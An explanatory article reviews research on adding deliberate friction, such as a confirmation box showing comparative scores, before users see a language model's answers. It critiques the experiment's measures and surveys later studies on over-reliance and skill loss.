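# Umang Bhatt and co-authors on adding friction to language model use

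## What is a friction, and why add one to a language model?

In research on how people work with AI, a friction is a small, deliberate obstacle that slows a person down before they see an AI model's answer but doesn't keep the answer from them. Suppose someone taking a quiz can get help from a language model (a system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text in reply to text). The question is how many circular tables a wedding with 190 guests needs if each table seats 8. The quiz-taker clicks a button to see the model's answer, but a red box appears with the text "Do you really want to see the prediction?" According to the box, the AI gets 3 out of 10 mathematics questions right on average, and the quiz-taker, based on an earlier warm-up, gets 4. The quiz-taker can click again to see the model's answer, or ignore the box and do the division themselves.

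Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, designed that box and tested it with 100 people. The first of the paper's nine authors is Katherine Collins of the University of Cambridge, and the last is Umang Bhatt, who was then at New York University and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI. Bhatt is now an assistant professor at Cambridge, in the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), and CHIA's page *Umang Bhatt* lists skill atrophy among Bhatt's research interests. The paper's first version dates from June 2024. The authors revised it that November, keeping the definition and the argument, and presented it in December at the *Workshop on Behavioral Machine Learning* at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Collins and the workshop's other organisers wanted to turn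 findings from the behavioural sciences into models that computers can use. The paper is short, and its authors call their observations preliminary.

Bhatt and co-authors adapt their definition from the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. A friction is something a designer adds on purpose to increase the time, effort or mental load of getting an AI output, "by prompting conscious consideration of the task at hand". Read strictly, that last clause excludes a box that people click away unread. The box is deliberate and takes them a second to dismiss, but it doesn't prompt them to consider anything. Whether a given button is a friction would then depend on what users think when they see it, which nobody can determine by looking at the interface. A looser reading, which requires only extra time, effort or thought, is easier to work with.

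Collins and colleagues compare three kinds of access to a model's answer. Under unrestricted access, anyone who wants the answer can see it. Under restricted access, the system withholds it. Under frictioned access, the answer is still available but takes slightly more effort to get. They focus on *selective* friction, which adds this effort only for some users or some questions, according to a stated rule.

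### The argument

Much work on language models aims to stop them producing illegal or toxic content. Collins and colleagues have a different worry. A perfectly harmless answer can still be one that the user would have been better off without. Set out in steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People who take a model's answers without checking them pass on its errors.
2. Over a longer period, heavy use of those answers may damage people's own capacity for critical thinking.
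3. Working a problem out for oneself can bring a deeper understanding than reading off the solution.
4. Blocking access to the model would deal with all this, but it could impair users' freedom.
5. So designers should sometimes slow access down instead, for the users and questions where the model's help is least likely to be worth having.

Step 1 concerns over-reliance, which includes accepting an AI output that is wrong. As evidence that models are often wrong, the authors cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found poor performance in arithmetic, debugging code and avoiding biased statements. Those examples are now dated, but the step doesn't depend on them. It requires only that a model sometimes errs where its user would not have, though such cases become rarer as models improve. The authors also call over-reliance "algorithm appreciation", though the label is imprecise. The term comes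 from a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues of people's preference for algorithmic over human judgment, and that preference is a mistake only when the algorithm's judgment is worse.

The second step is the weakest as written, because Collins and colleagues name the danger but cite no study of people losing skills through language models. Evidence on skill loss has appeared since. For the third step, they cite two works on learning by doing, from 1987 and 2013, which are about education in general and predate today's language models.

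Step 4 makes friction attractive. Computer scientists already had methods for making a model abstain on chosen cases and leave them to a person. Collins and colleagues call full restriction "spartan", and add that in some settings nobody could justify withholding the model from users. Requiring a second click is much easier to defend because users keep full access to the model, though it is also much easier for them to ignore.

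The paper does not discuss a tension between two possible aims of friction. If the aim is to prevent errors, the people to slow down are those who know more than the model, because they stand to lose by following it. If the aim is to preserve or build skill, a good candidate is the struggling student, who needs the practice and is most tempted by the model's answer. The red box suits the first aim, but it appears only to people who outscored the model, so struggling students never see it.

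### Nudges, microboundaries and cognitive forcing

As far as they know, Collins and colleagues are the first to study applying friction selectively to language models. They don't claim to have invented friction itself, which they note also goes by the names nudge, microboundary and cognitive forcing. These ideas come from different fields and work in rather different ways.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose so that their behaviour shifts in a predictable direction, without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. A shop nudges its customers if it moves fruit to eye level, but not if it stops selling crisps. Thaler wrote in the editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) that the aim is to help people choose better "as judged by themselves". He uses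 "sludge" for the bad counterpart, which makes wise choices harder. In the preface to the 2021 edition of their book, Thaler and Sunstein give the example of long forms that people must fill in to get a permit or financial aid, and they want every organisation to find and eliminate needless sludge.

The same extra click could be a nudge or sludge. It is a nudge if users are glad of the pause when they think about it later, and sludge if it only delays, by a few seconds, an answer they had good reason to want. Many nudges work on people who are not paying attention, as when a shopper takes the fruit because it is in front of them, but Collins and colleagues want their red box to make people pay attention.

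In that respect it is closer to a microboundary. Cox, Gould, Cecchinato and colleagues (2016), in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, use this term for a small obstacle just before an action that gives a person a moment to reflect. They argue against the usual advice to designers to make everything as effortless as possible. Drawing on a common distinction in psychology, they argue that a brief delay can switch a person from System 1, the fast and automatic thinking that runs most of daily life, to System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They compare this to freezing a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still spend the money, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may reconsider.

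Some of their examples are frictions that people set up for themselves. Office workers who kept finding themselves answering work email on a Saturday night put their work and personal accounts in separate apps. They also cite an experiment in which participants copied numbers from a screen more accurately when the font was harder to read. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that people who are locked out of a system for too long go off and do something else. They also left open whether microboundaries wear off as people get used to them, which is an obvious worry about a box that pops up on every mathematics question.

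Cognitive forcing comes from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments stem from faulty thinking, and that doctors can learn to catch it. The strategies are habits of self-monitoring that doctors learn in training and apply to their own reasoning. A later review by Croskerry, Geeta Singhal and Sílvia Mamede, *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), places such habits in a wider family of "forcing functions" that vary in strength. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that nobody can give one by mistake. At the weak end, somebody gently encourages the right response. Restricted access to a language model would sit roughly at the strong end, and frictioned access roughly at the weak end.

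The medical idea has had a mixed record. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors and medical students ten short cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half the participants had to work through a checklist built on the word SLOW (with prompts such as "Sure?" and "Opposite") before they could move on. They averaged 2.8 correct answers, against 3.1 for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also didn't take significantly longer, and the researchers wondered whether people had simply clicked through the prompts. The trial ended with 76 usable participants instead of the planned 168 or so, which was too few to rule out a modest benefit. Doctors in separate interviews liked the tool and felt that it made them more thoughtful, even though the trial found no measurable gain in accuracy.

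### Forcing people to think about AI advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice three years before the friction paper. They doubted the standard remedy for over-reliance, which was to show people an AI's reasons so that they would notice bad ones. They suspected that hardly anyone reads explanations that closely, and that people instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good and then go along with its advice.

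To test this, they showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it with something low in carbohydrate that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers deliberately had it misidentify the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some conditions, the suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants had to press a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first, which they could then revise. Another condition had no AI. Each participant worked under two conditions.

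When the AI had the ingredient wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people in the forcing conditions. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient on those questions from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI managed 49%. Forcing therefore reduced the harm from bad advice, though much of it remained.

Over all the questions, forcing made no difference. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without. If people did better on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, but the total hardly moved, they presumably did a little worse on the rest. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that their success rate where the AI was right dropped from about 72% to about 67%. This drop would be expected if forcing also leads to some under-reliance, with people passing over advice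 that would have helped them.

Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that cut over-reliance the most. The evidence for this is mainly correlational, since average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the others, though participants did find the forcing designs more complex. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call Need for Cognition, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% when the advice was bad. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

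The press-to-see button matters for interpreting the later work because everyone in the comparison group had one. Collins and colleagues concede that the button could itself count as a friction. Their study therefore measures the effect of adding a second click and a message to the first click.

### Algorithmic resignation

The idea of being selective comes more directly from *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024), by Bhatt and Sargeant, two of the nine authors. The paper addresses organisations that give their staff access to AI. They argue that written policies about when to use it are not enough, because even partial automation can make people complacent. They propose "algorithmic resignation", in which the organisation builds limits into the system so that in certain situations the AI disengages and a person decides unaided.

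Bhatt and Sargeant give three kinds of grounds for this. The first is the system's performance. If a question falls outside the model's training data, or the model is very uncertain, showing its output would probably make the human decision worse, and the organisation can set an uncertainty threshold above which staff do not see it. The second is the user's expertise. A junior doctor may gain more from AI assistance than a senior one, but they suggest that an experienced doctor might need a nudge towards the AI's prediction as a check on overconfidence. The third is sociotechnical, meaning the norms, rules and laws around the work. A law firm might allow ChatGPT for internal research but forbid it in dealings with clients, regardless of the model's quality or the lawyer's ability.

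Bhatt and Sargeant count disclaimers and guidance as softer forms of resignation. In a passage headed "Nudging over Resigning", they acknowledge that withdrawing AI from certain people may be too strong a measure, or may treat them unequally. An organisation could discourage use instead. Their example is a content moderation tool that, when highly uncertain, warns the moderator and suggests a manual review.

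The friction paper takes up this milder option and keeps the same grounds for selection. A friction, like an abstention, can depend on how the model behaves, what the user knows or the sociotechnical setting. Bhatt and Sargeant defend resignation largely by its benefits to the organisation, which saves money, protects its reputation and stays within the law. An employer may restrict its employees' tools for reasons like these whether or not the employees agree. Collins and colleagues have in mind students and people looking things up, and they appeal instead to the user's own learning and judgment. That standard is harder to meet because the designer must know when a particular person would do better alone. Their experiment used a rough proxy for this, a warm-up quiz with five questions on each topic.

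## How did the experiment work, and what did it find?

Collins and colleagues recruited 100 people in the United States, all with English as a first language, through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned each person to a baseline group or a friction group. Each session lasted about half an hour and began with a warm-up quiz, in which both groups answered 20 four-option questions without AI, five each on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high-school computer science and high-school biology. Participants did not find out during the quiz whether their answers were right.

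Participants then answered 40 test questions, ten on each topic, and could press a button to see the model's prediction. In the baseline group, the button highlighted the model's choice. In the friction group, it sometimes brought up the red box instead, and participants had to click again to see the highlight. After each question, participants found out whether they had answered correctly. They also found out whether the model was correct, but only if they had looked at its answer, so those who seldom looked learned little about how good it was.

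Participants had only a slight financial incentive to answer accurately. They earned $9 an hour, and the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers that could raise this to $10, or 50 cents more for the session. Everyone ultimately received the bonus. Participants also had to spend at least 15 seconds on each test question. This gave them a reason to try the problem themselves, but they could also use the wait to read the red box and click through it. The second click therefore delayed them less than it would delay somebody in a hurry.

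### Modiste, and a model made worse on purpose

The interface and the model's answers came from an earlier project, in which Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built Modiste, a tool that learns when a particular person does better with an AI's answer on the screen and when they do better without it. The paper, *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, appeared in April 2025 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference.

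Modiste learns when to show the AI's answer as a person works through questions. In one version, it shows or hides the answer at random for the first 25 questions. For each later question, it finds the eight most similar ones the person has already done, compares the person's error rates on them with and without the AI's answer, and usually picks the option with the lower rate. Bhatt and colleagues tried Modiste with 50 people on questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. People using it made fewer errors than people with no AI, but on average they did no better than people who always saw the AI's answer. Most participants did better with the AI's answers, so hiding them had little benefit. The exception was mathematics, where the AI did poorly and Modiste often learned to hide its answers.

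When Modiste withholds the AI's answer, the person has no way to see it. In an appendix, Bhatt and colleagues worry that organisations could use such a system to keep people away from a model, and suggest milder measures, such as hiding the answer behind a click. The friction study follows that suggestion. It also replaces Modiste's continual learning with a fixed rule that uses the quiz score but not the person's later performance.

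The answers came from text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI shut down on 4 January 2024, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page. That was more than five months before the friction paper appeared. Participants saw stored answers that the researchers had collected for Modiste.

In the Modiste study, the model's answers were right 87% of the time on foreign policy, 91% on computer science and 89% on biology, but only 29% on mathematics. Bhatt and colleagues had deliberately lowered the mathematics figure to mimic situations in which a person who is stuck has no good help available. Collins and colleagues then randomly worsened the answers on two more topics, which brought foreign policy down to 30% and computer science to 60%. Only biology kept the model's natural accuracy of roughly 90%. On mathematics and foreign policy, the model did barely better than guessing among four options, which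 would be right 25% of the time.

They worsened the answers because the red box appears only to people who outscore the model. With the original answers, participants would have needed a perfect five out of five on the quiz to see the box for foreign policy, computer science or biology, and hardly anyone would have scored that high. With the worsened answers, most people would qualify for the box on two topics, some on a third, and few or none on a fourth.

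### The rule, worked through

Written as a formula, the rule is

friction(x) = 1[User > LLM]

where x is a question, "User" is the person's quiz score on the topic of x, and "LLM" is the model's average accuracy on that topic. The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If it equals 1 for a topic, the box stands in the way on all ten test questions about that topic. A tie brings no box.

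With five quiz questions per topic, a score can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so the thresholds are coarse:

- **Foreign policy and mathematics (model at about 30%).** One correct answer gives 20%, which is too low. Two give 40%, which triggers the box.
- **Computer science (about 60%).** Three correct answers only tie with the model, so it takes four.
- **Biology (about 90%).** Four correct answers give 80%, so it takes all five.

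The lowest of these thresholds is easy to reach by luck. A person who guesses every answer has about a 24% chance of getting none of the five right and about a 40% chance of getting exactly one right. That leaves a 37% chance of getting two or more right, in which case the guesser sees the box and is rated as more skilled than the model. The rule can also err in the other direction. Someone who can answer 60% of the mathematics questions, twice the model's rate, still has about a 9% chance of scoring 0 or 1 and never seeing the box. Luck matters much less at the higher thresholds. A pure guesser gets four or more right less than 2% of the time, and all five about once in a thousand attempts.

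The box states both scores out of ten, a format Collins and colleagues took from earlier work by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan. The person's figure is their quiz score doubled, so two lucky guesses produce an estimate of 4 out of 10.

Two errors in the paper can confuse a reader. The first is a reversed inequality in the formula, printed as 1[LLM > User]. Taken literally, it would slow people down on the topics where the model is better than they are. The error is in both the June and November versions, but the surrounding text describes the rule correctly, and the results are consistent with that description. Under the printed formula, nearly everyone would have qualified for the box in biology, but nobody did.

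The second slip is in the group sizes. The friction group must have had 53 people and the baseline group 47, but Collins and colleagues reverse these numbers when they describe assigning people to the two conditions, and their June version adds "respectively". Elsewhere they put the friction group at 53, and they report that the rule applied to 49 of its members in mathematics, which would be impossible in a group of 47.

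Of those 53, the rule applied to 42 on foreign policy, 49 on mathematics, 12 on computer science and none on biology. These counts are based on quiz scores, so they may include people who never saw the box on a topic because they never pressed the first button.

### Clicks, accuracy and beliefs

The main measure was the click rate, the share of questions on which a participant chose to see the model's answer. Where the box was in place, Collins and colleagues counted only the second click. Someone who pressed the first button, read the box and decided not to continue was therefore counted the same as someone who pressed nothing. The published results do not separate these two cases, so it is unclear how often people changed their minds at the box and how often they never pressed the first button.

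The click rate was lower in the friction group on all four topics. Each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing several topics. The authors show the rates only in a bar chart without printed figures, so the paper doesn't give the exact size of its central effect.

Accuracy barely changed. The table below gives the averages as percentages for the baseline group, then the friction group. At the end of the session, participants used sliders to estimate how many questions out of 100 on each topic the AI would get right, and how many they would get right without it. The last two columns show those estimates.

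| Topic | Model's real accuracy | Participants' accuracy | Estimate of own accuracy without AI | Estimate of the AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | about 30 | 40 → 46 | 35 → 47 | 53 → 45 |
| Mathematics | about 30 | 67 → 66 | 47 → 58 | 63 → 57 |
| Computer science | about 60 | 55 → 58 | 25 → 36 | 58 → 53 |
| Biology | about 90 | 67 → 67 | 40 → 48 | 60 → 55 |

Averaged over the four topics, participants got about 57% right in the baseline group and 59% in the friction group. None of the differences in accuracy was significant. The largest was on foreign policy, where the friction group scored six percentage points higher. One would hope for an improvement there, since the model was right only 30% of the time.

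People in the baseline group estimated the AI's accuracy at between 53% and 63% on every topic, while its real accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. They rated it highest in mathematics, one of its two worst topics, even though anyone who regularly asked for its answers there would have seen it get most of them wrong. They may have believed the AI was good at mathematics before the experiment. One participant in the Modiste study wrote that they had expected an AI to excel at anything with a set answer, such as mathematics, and to fail at political questions.

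The red box did little to correct this. In mathematics, 49 of the 53 people in the friction group encountered the box, which showed that the AI gets about 3 questions in 10 right, but the group's average estimate at the end was still 57%. Some people may never have opened the box, and others may have clicked past it without taking in the numbers.

People in the friction group rated themselves higher and the AI lower on all four topics. It is hard to judge how reliable these shifts are because the paper leaves unclear what the margins around its estimates measure. Collins and colleagues report margins of 6 to 8 points and call them standard errors, which measure how much an average would vary by chance from one sample to the next. But with about 50 people and a scale from 0 to 100, a standard error cannot be much above 7 points, so at least the 8-point margins must be something else.

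If the margins are close to standard errors, none of the shifts in belief can be distinguished from chance. They could instead be 95% margins, which are about twice as wide. The rise in people's estimates of themselves would then be statistically significant on foreign policy and computer science, and barely so on mathematics, before any correction for multiple comparisons. The fall in their estimates of the AI would not be significant on any topic. The authors write only that friction "may sway" these beliefs, and they report no significance test for them.

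### Answer times and the comparison inside the friction group

People in the friction group took a little longer on each question, especially on the topics where the box was common. They averaged 23.3 seconds on foreign policy, compared with 18.5 in the baseline group, and 27.3 seconds on mathematics, compared with 23.2. The gap was under a second on computer science and biology. Collins and colleagues found no generally significant difference. People may have used the extra time to think, but they may just as easily have spent those four or five seconds reading the box. The 15-second minimum makes the times harder to interpret, because someone who reached an answer in five seconds and someone who needed fourteen would both have had to wait.

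Collins and colleagues also compared, topic by topic, people in the friction group who got the box with those who didn't. Those who got it clicked less. The authors warn that this comparison is biased, because people get the box only if they outscore the model in the quiz, and people who know a topic well may be less inclined to ask for help anyway. The groups are also uneven in size. In mathematics, 49 people qualified for the box and only 4 did not, so one or two people could change the average for the smaller group a good deal. Computer science was somewhat more balanced, with 12 who qualified and 41 who did not, and no comparison was possible in biology.

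The comparison between the two groups avoids this bias because participants were assigned at random, but it measures the effect of being in the friction group as a whole. On computer science, for example, the friction group's click rate averages 12 people who had outscored the model with 41 who could see its answer with a single click.

### Why people clicked, and why they didn't

After the test, the researchers asked participants why they had looked at the model's answer. In most of the replies they reprint, participants said either that they had no idea of the answer and hoped the model would do better, or that they already had an answer in mind and wanted to see whether the model's answer matched.

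A few participants clicked for reasons that had little to do with getting help. One was curious what the model would choose, whether or not they already knew the answer, and wrote, "I had to look." Another had noticed that the AI made mistakes but kept clicking even when sure of the answer, because it was satisfying to be right when the AI was wrong. Collins and colleagues think clicks made out of curiosity or to double-check an answer probably reduced the measured effect of the friction.

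Some participants cited the red box as a reason for not clicking. One called the prompt "a major factor" and wrote that its data had shown them to be "twice as likely to get it right". They didn't make the comparison clear, but if it was with the AI, it would match a quiz score of three out of five on a topic where the model scored 30%. Another mentioned being told that the AI would mostly get it wrong. Other participants gave reasons that would apply without the box. One preferred to make a good guess and learn from being wrong. Another thought that clicking probably wouldn't have hurt, but that they would take less pride in a correct answer if the AI had it too.

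The authors selected these replies, which they call exemplary, and do not report how many people gave each reason. The replies do show that at least some participants read the message and acted on it, and did not just find a second click tiresome.

### Fewer clicks in biology

The friction group clicked the button significantly less often than the baseline group on biology questions, which surprised Collins and colleagues. The button worked the same way for both groups on these questions, because none of the 53 people in the friction group had scored five out of five on the biology quiz, so none of them faced a red box. The researchers call this a spillover effect, a change in behaviour on a topic where they had added no friction.

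The same effect may explain part of the fall in the computer science group's click rate, since 41 of the 53 people there didn't qualify for the box. But the published averages don't show how much of the fall came from the 12 who did. Biology gives clearer evidence because no one there qualified.

The authors offer two explanations, which they describe as speculation. One is that the box lowers people's opinion of the AI in general, because whenever it appears, it shows the AI doing worse than the reader. Someone who reads on a mathematics question that the AI scores 3 out of 10 may conclude that it is also weak in biology, and stop consulting it there too. The authors cite as support the lower estimates of the AI's accuracy on all four topics.

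The other explanation is that telling people they outperform an AI on one subject may make them more confident in their own ability on the others, and readier to answer alone. Collins and colleagues point to the friction group's higher estimates of its own ability, which in biology averaged 48%, against 40% in the baseline group. Both processes could be at work, and the authors leave separating them to later experiments.

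## Do fewer clicks mean less over-reliance or more skill?

Collins and colleagues conclude that well-designed frictions can reduce "instances of over-reliance". Their evidence is the lower click rate, but people can look at a wrong answer without accepting it.

Suppose two people face the question about tables for 190 wedding guests, and the model wrongly highlights 23. The first has already worked out the answer, 24, and clicks out of curiosity but keeps that answer. The second has no idea, clicks and enters 23. Only the second person has over-relied on the model, but both add one click to the total. A box that deterred only people like the first would lower the click rate without preventing any errors.

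Collins and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether a participant needed the model's answer or gained anything from it, because they recorded only final answers. For later studies, they suggest asking participants for an answer before showing them the model's.

### Better measures of reliance

Most experiments on AI advice already record people's own answers before showing them the AI's. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers can then calculate the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, they can use the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the AI's figure. A person who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 140 and settles on 110 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. *Measuring and Mitigating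 Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), which also has Bhatt as its last author, describes both measures.

The switch fraction alone can't identify over-reliance because it includes switches to correct AI answers as well as wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that can. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Successful friction would raise relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance.

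This measurement could itself reduce over-reliance, because making people commit to an answer first is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. The red box would then have less over-reliance left to reduce. To avoid this problem, the researchers could instead count how often each group chose the option that the model had wrongly picked, since both groups in the friction study saw the same questions and the model's answers were fixed in advance. If the friction group did so less often, the box would have reduced over-reliance, even though nobody could tell which individual answers people had copied. Collins and colleagues do not report this count.

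Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, applied similar logic to free writing, where there is no single answer to accept or reject. They compared every participant's text with the same AI suggestion. Texts by people who had not seen the suggestion showed how much resemblance to expect by coincidence. Among the 47 participants, those who had seen a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment.

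Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to judge reliance by its outcomes, such as whether users achieved what they set out to do. For advice and planning, that may mean checking days or weeks later. They define over-reliance as using the model and failing to get the result the user wanted. That definition seems too strict, since a person can follow sensible advice and be unlucky, but it draws attention to effects that click rates can't measure.

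They also separate over-reliance from overdependence. Over-reliance is a failure of judgment on one occasion, while overdependence is a habit of letting the system replace one's thinking and learning. Either can occur without the other. A student who copies a hundred correct answers has accepted no errors but may have learned nothing. In the 2024 paper, Collins and colleagues treat fewer clicks as progress against both problems. In the later one, Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same experiment more cautiously, as evidence that an extra click can reduce reliance.

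### What "no significant change in accuracy" leaves open

Accuracy did not change significantly, which Collins and colleagues regard as further support for the idea that friction benefits critical thinking. But a non-significant difference may still be large if the study is too small to measure it precisely.

The table gives a 95% interval for each difference, calculated from the published averages and margins. Each interval has two versions because the paper is unclear about what its margins measure. All figures are in percentage points, and a positive number means the friction group did better.

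| Topic | Difference in accuracy | Interval if the margins are standard errors | Interval if they are 95% margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | +6 | −7 to +19 | 0 to +12 |
| Mathematics | −1 | −16 to +14 | −9 to +7 |
| Computer science | +3 | −8 to +14 | −3 to +9 |
| Biology | 0 | −13 to +13 | −6 to +6 |

If the paper's margins are standard errors, as labelled, friction could have lowered people's mathematics scores by 16 points or raised them by 14. The narrower intervals are more plausible, because some of the paper's other margins are too wide to be standard errors. Even the narrower interval for mathematics allows a loss of 9 points.

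To show that friction is harmless, researchers would have to state beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, say 5 points, and then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one. If scores vary about as much as the narrower intervals imply, a study would need roughly 135 people in each group just to get the interval down to plus or minus 5 points.

There may also have been little over-reliance to remove in mathematics. The baseline group got 67% right using a model that was right about 30% of the time. If people had often adopted its answers, they would have scored much lower, so many of the clicks that the box prevented may have been harmless. A benefit is more likely to show up in foreign policy, where the baseline group did little better than the model. On the narrower reading, the friction group's gain falls just short of significance.

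### Which part of the box did the work?

The red box added a second click, a question about whether people really wanted the prediction, and a statement that they had outscored the AI. Any of these could have lowered the click rate. Designers can add an extra click to any product, but they need a reliable estimate of each user's skill to tell people how they compare with the AI.

A trial with four randomly assigned groups could separate them:

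1. One click shows the model's answer.
2. A second click is needed, on a button with a neutral label.
3. The second button comes with the question "Do you really want to see the prediction?"
4. The second button comes with the question and the two scores.

Each group would face one more element than the group before it, so the difference between neighbouring groups would measure what that element adds. Everyone would take the warm-up quiz, and the researchers would compare only people who had outscored the model on the topic. Collins and colleagues could already make this comparison between their two groups, because the baseline group took the quiz too. This would avoid the bias in their comparison of people who got the box with people who did not.

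The study never tests the scores without the second click. A fifth group could see the two scores beside the ordinary button. If that group clicked as rarely as people facing the full box, the second click would be an unnecessary inconvenience.

### The drop in biology

The spillover into biology looks worse for friction than the other results, because relying on the model was most justified in biology. The model was right about 90% of the time there, compared with 67% for participants. Someone who guessed instead of using its answer was probably under-relying on it.

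But under-reliance was already common without the box. Anyone who clicked on every biology question and copied the answer would have scored about 90%, while the baseline group scored only 67%. The friction group clicked less and also scored 67%, so the box may have added to the under-reliance, but the study detected no resulting loss of accuracy.

It is unclear why people clicked less. Collins and colleagues suggest that the box lowered people's opinion of the model or raised their opinion of themselves. In biology, neither shift is distinguishable from chance, even on the narrower reading of the margins. The researchers also measured these opinions only at the end of the session. By then, people who had clicked less had seen fewer of the model's biology answers, and so less evidence of how good it was. Their lower opinion of the model could therefore be a result of clicking less.

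Even in mathematics, where nearly everyone qualified for the box, the friction group greatly overestimated the AI. If the warning did so little there, it is hard to see how people could have generalised from it and changed their view of the AI in biology.

A simpler possibility is that people got tired of the box. They couldn't tell in advance whether pressing the button would bring it up, so some may have stopped pressing, whatever the topic. The four-group trial would help test this too. If a neutral second button also reduced clicks in biology, the drop could have happened without any change in people's beliefs about the AI.

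The lower click rates could also be due to chance. The same 100 people produced all four rates, so if the friction group happened to contain more people who like to work alone, its rates would be lower on every topic. The significance tests make this unlikely but can't exclude it. Researchers could check by letting everyone use the ordinary button for a few questions before introducing the box.

### What happens to skill when the AI is gone

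Collins and colleagues tested participants without AI at the start of the session but not at the end, so their study contains no evidence about skill. Other researchers have since run that kind of test.

The best-known experiment took place in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but no answers, and some with no AI.

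KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Students with the hint-only version solved 127% more practice problems than those with no AI and did about as well on the test.

This supports the worry behind friction, since easy access to answers did harm learning. It is weaker evidence that friction is the remedy. The hint-only tutor withheld the answers, which is closer to what the friction paper calls restricted access, whereas an extra click still gives the complete solution to any student willing to click twice. The hints also prevented the loss in learning but produced no gain, even though students scored much better in practice, so performance with AI is a poor guide to what people have learned.

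In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17% lower and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The researchers had told everyone to finish as quickly as possible, which may have discouraged people from stopping to learn.

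Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. In three of these, average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%, and in the other three from 65% to 86%. The highest scorers had the AI write code and then worked to understand it. Other high scorers asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions. Each pattern included only a handful of people, and they chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may have asked better questions. But if the result holds, friction that discourages every request equally would deter people from asking for explanations as well as finished code.

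The losses can appear quickly. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 168 people reading-comprehension problems. About half of the people had AI help, which the researchers later removed. Everyone did the last three problems unaided. People who had lost the AI solved 76% of these and skipped more than those who never had it, who solved 89%. The difference could reflect a loss of motivation as much as of ability.

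Not every experiment finds harm from AI use. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants completed a task with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't, and among people with less education they did modestly better. But the questions were about the same task, so people may have been remembering a good answer that the AI had helped them find.

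All of these results are short-term. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like those in the Turkish school and with the programmers do not establish a lasting loss of skill. They mostly concern skills that people failed to gain. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study on the loss of an existing skill, in which experienced endoscopists who had worked with AI for months found fewer precancerous growths without it than they had before.

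Logging more clicks would not answer the question either. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of AI use are much better evidence of how people apply the skills they already have than of whether they are forming new ones.

### Frictions tested since

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, August 2026) compared six frictions. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight short texts, one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. One friction showed the chatbot's reply only while users held down four keys, and another removed it after 15 seconds. A third required prompts of at least 20 words, and a fourth required users to draft an answer before getting the reply. In the last two, the chatbot gave one sentence at a time or responded only with questions.

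All six frictions increased workload, writing time and people's sense that the text was their own. People took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the 20-word rule. On average, every friction made writing with AI slower than writing alone.

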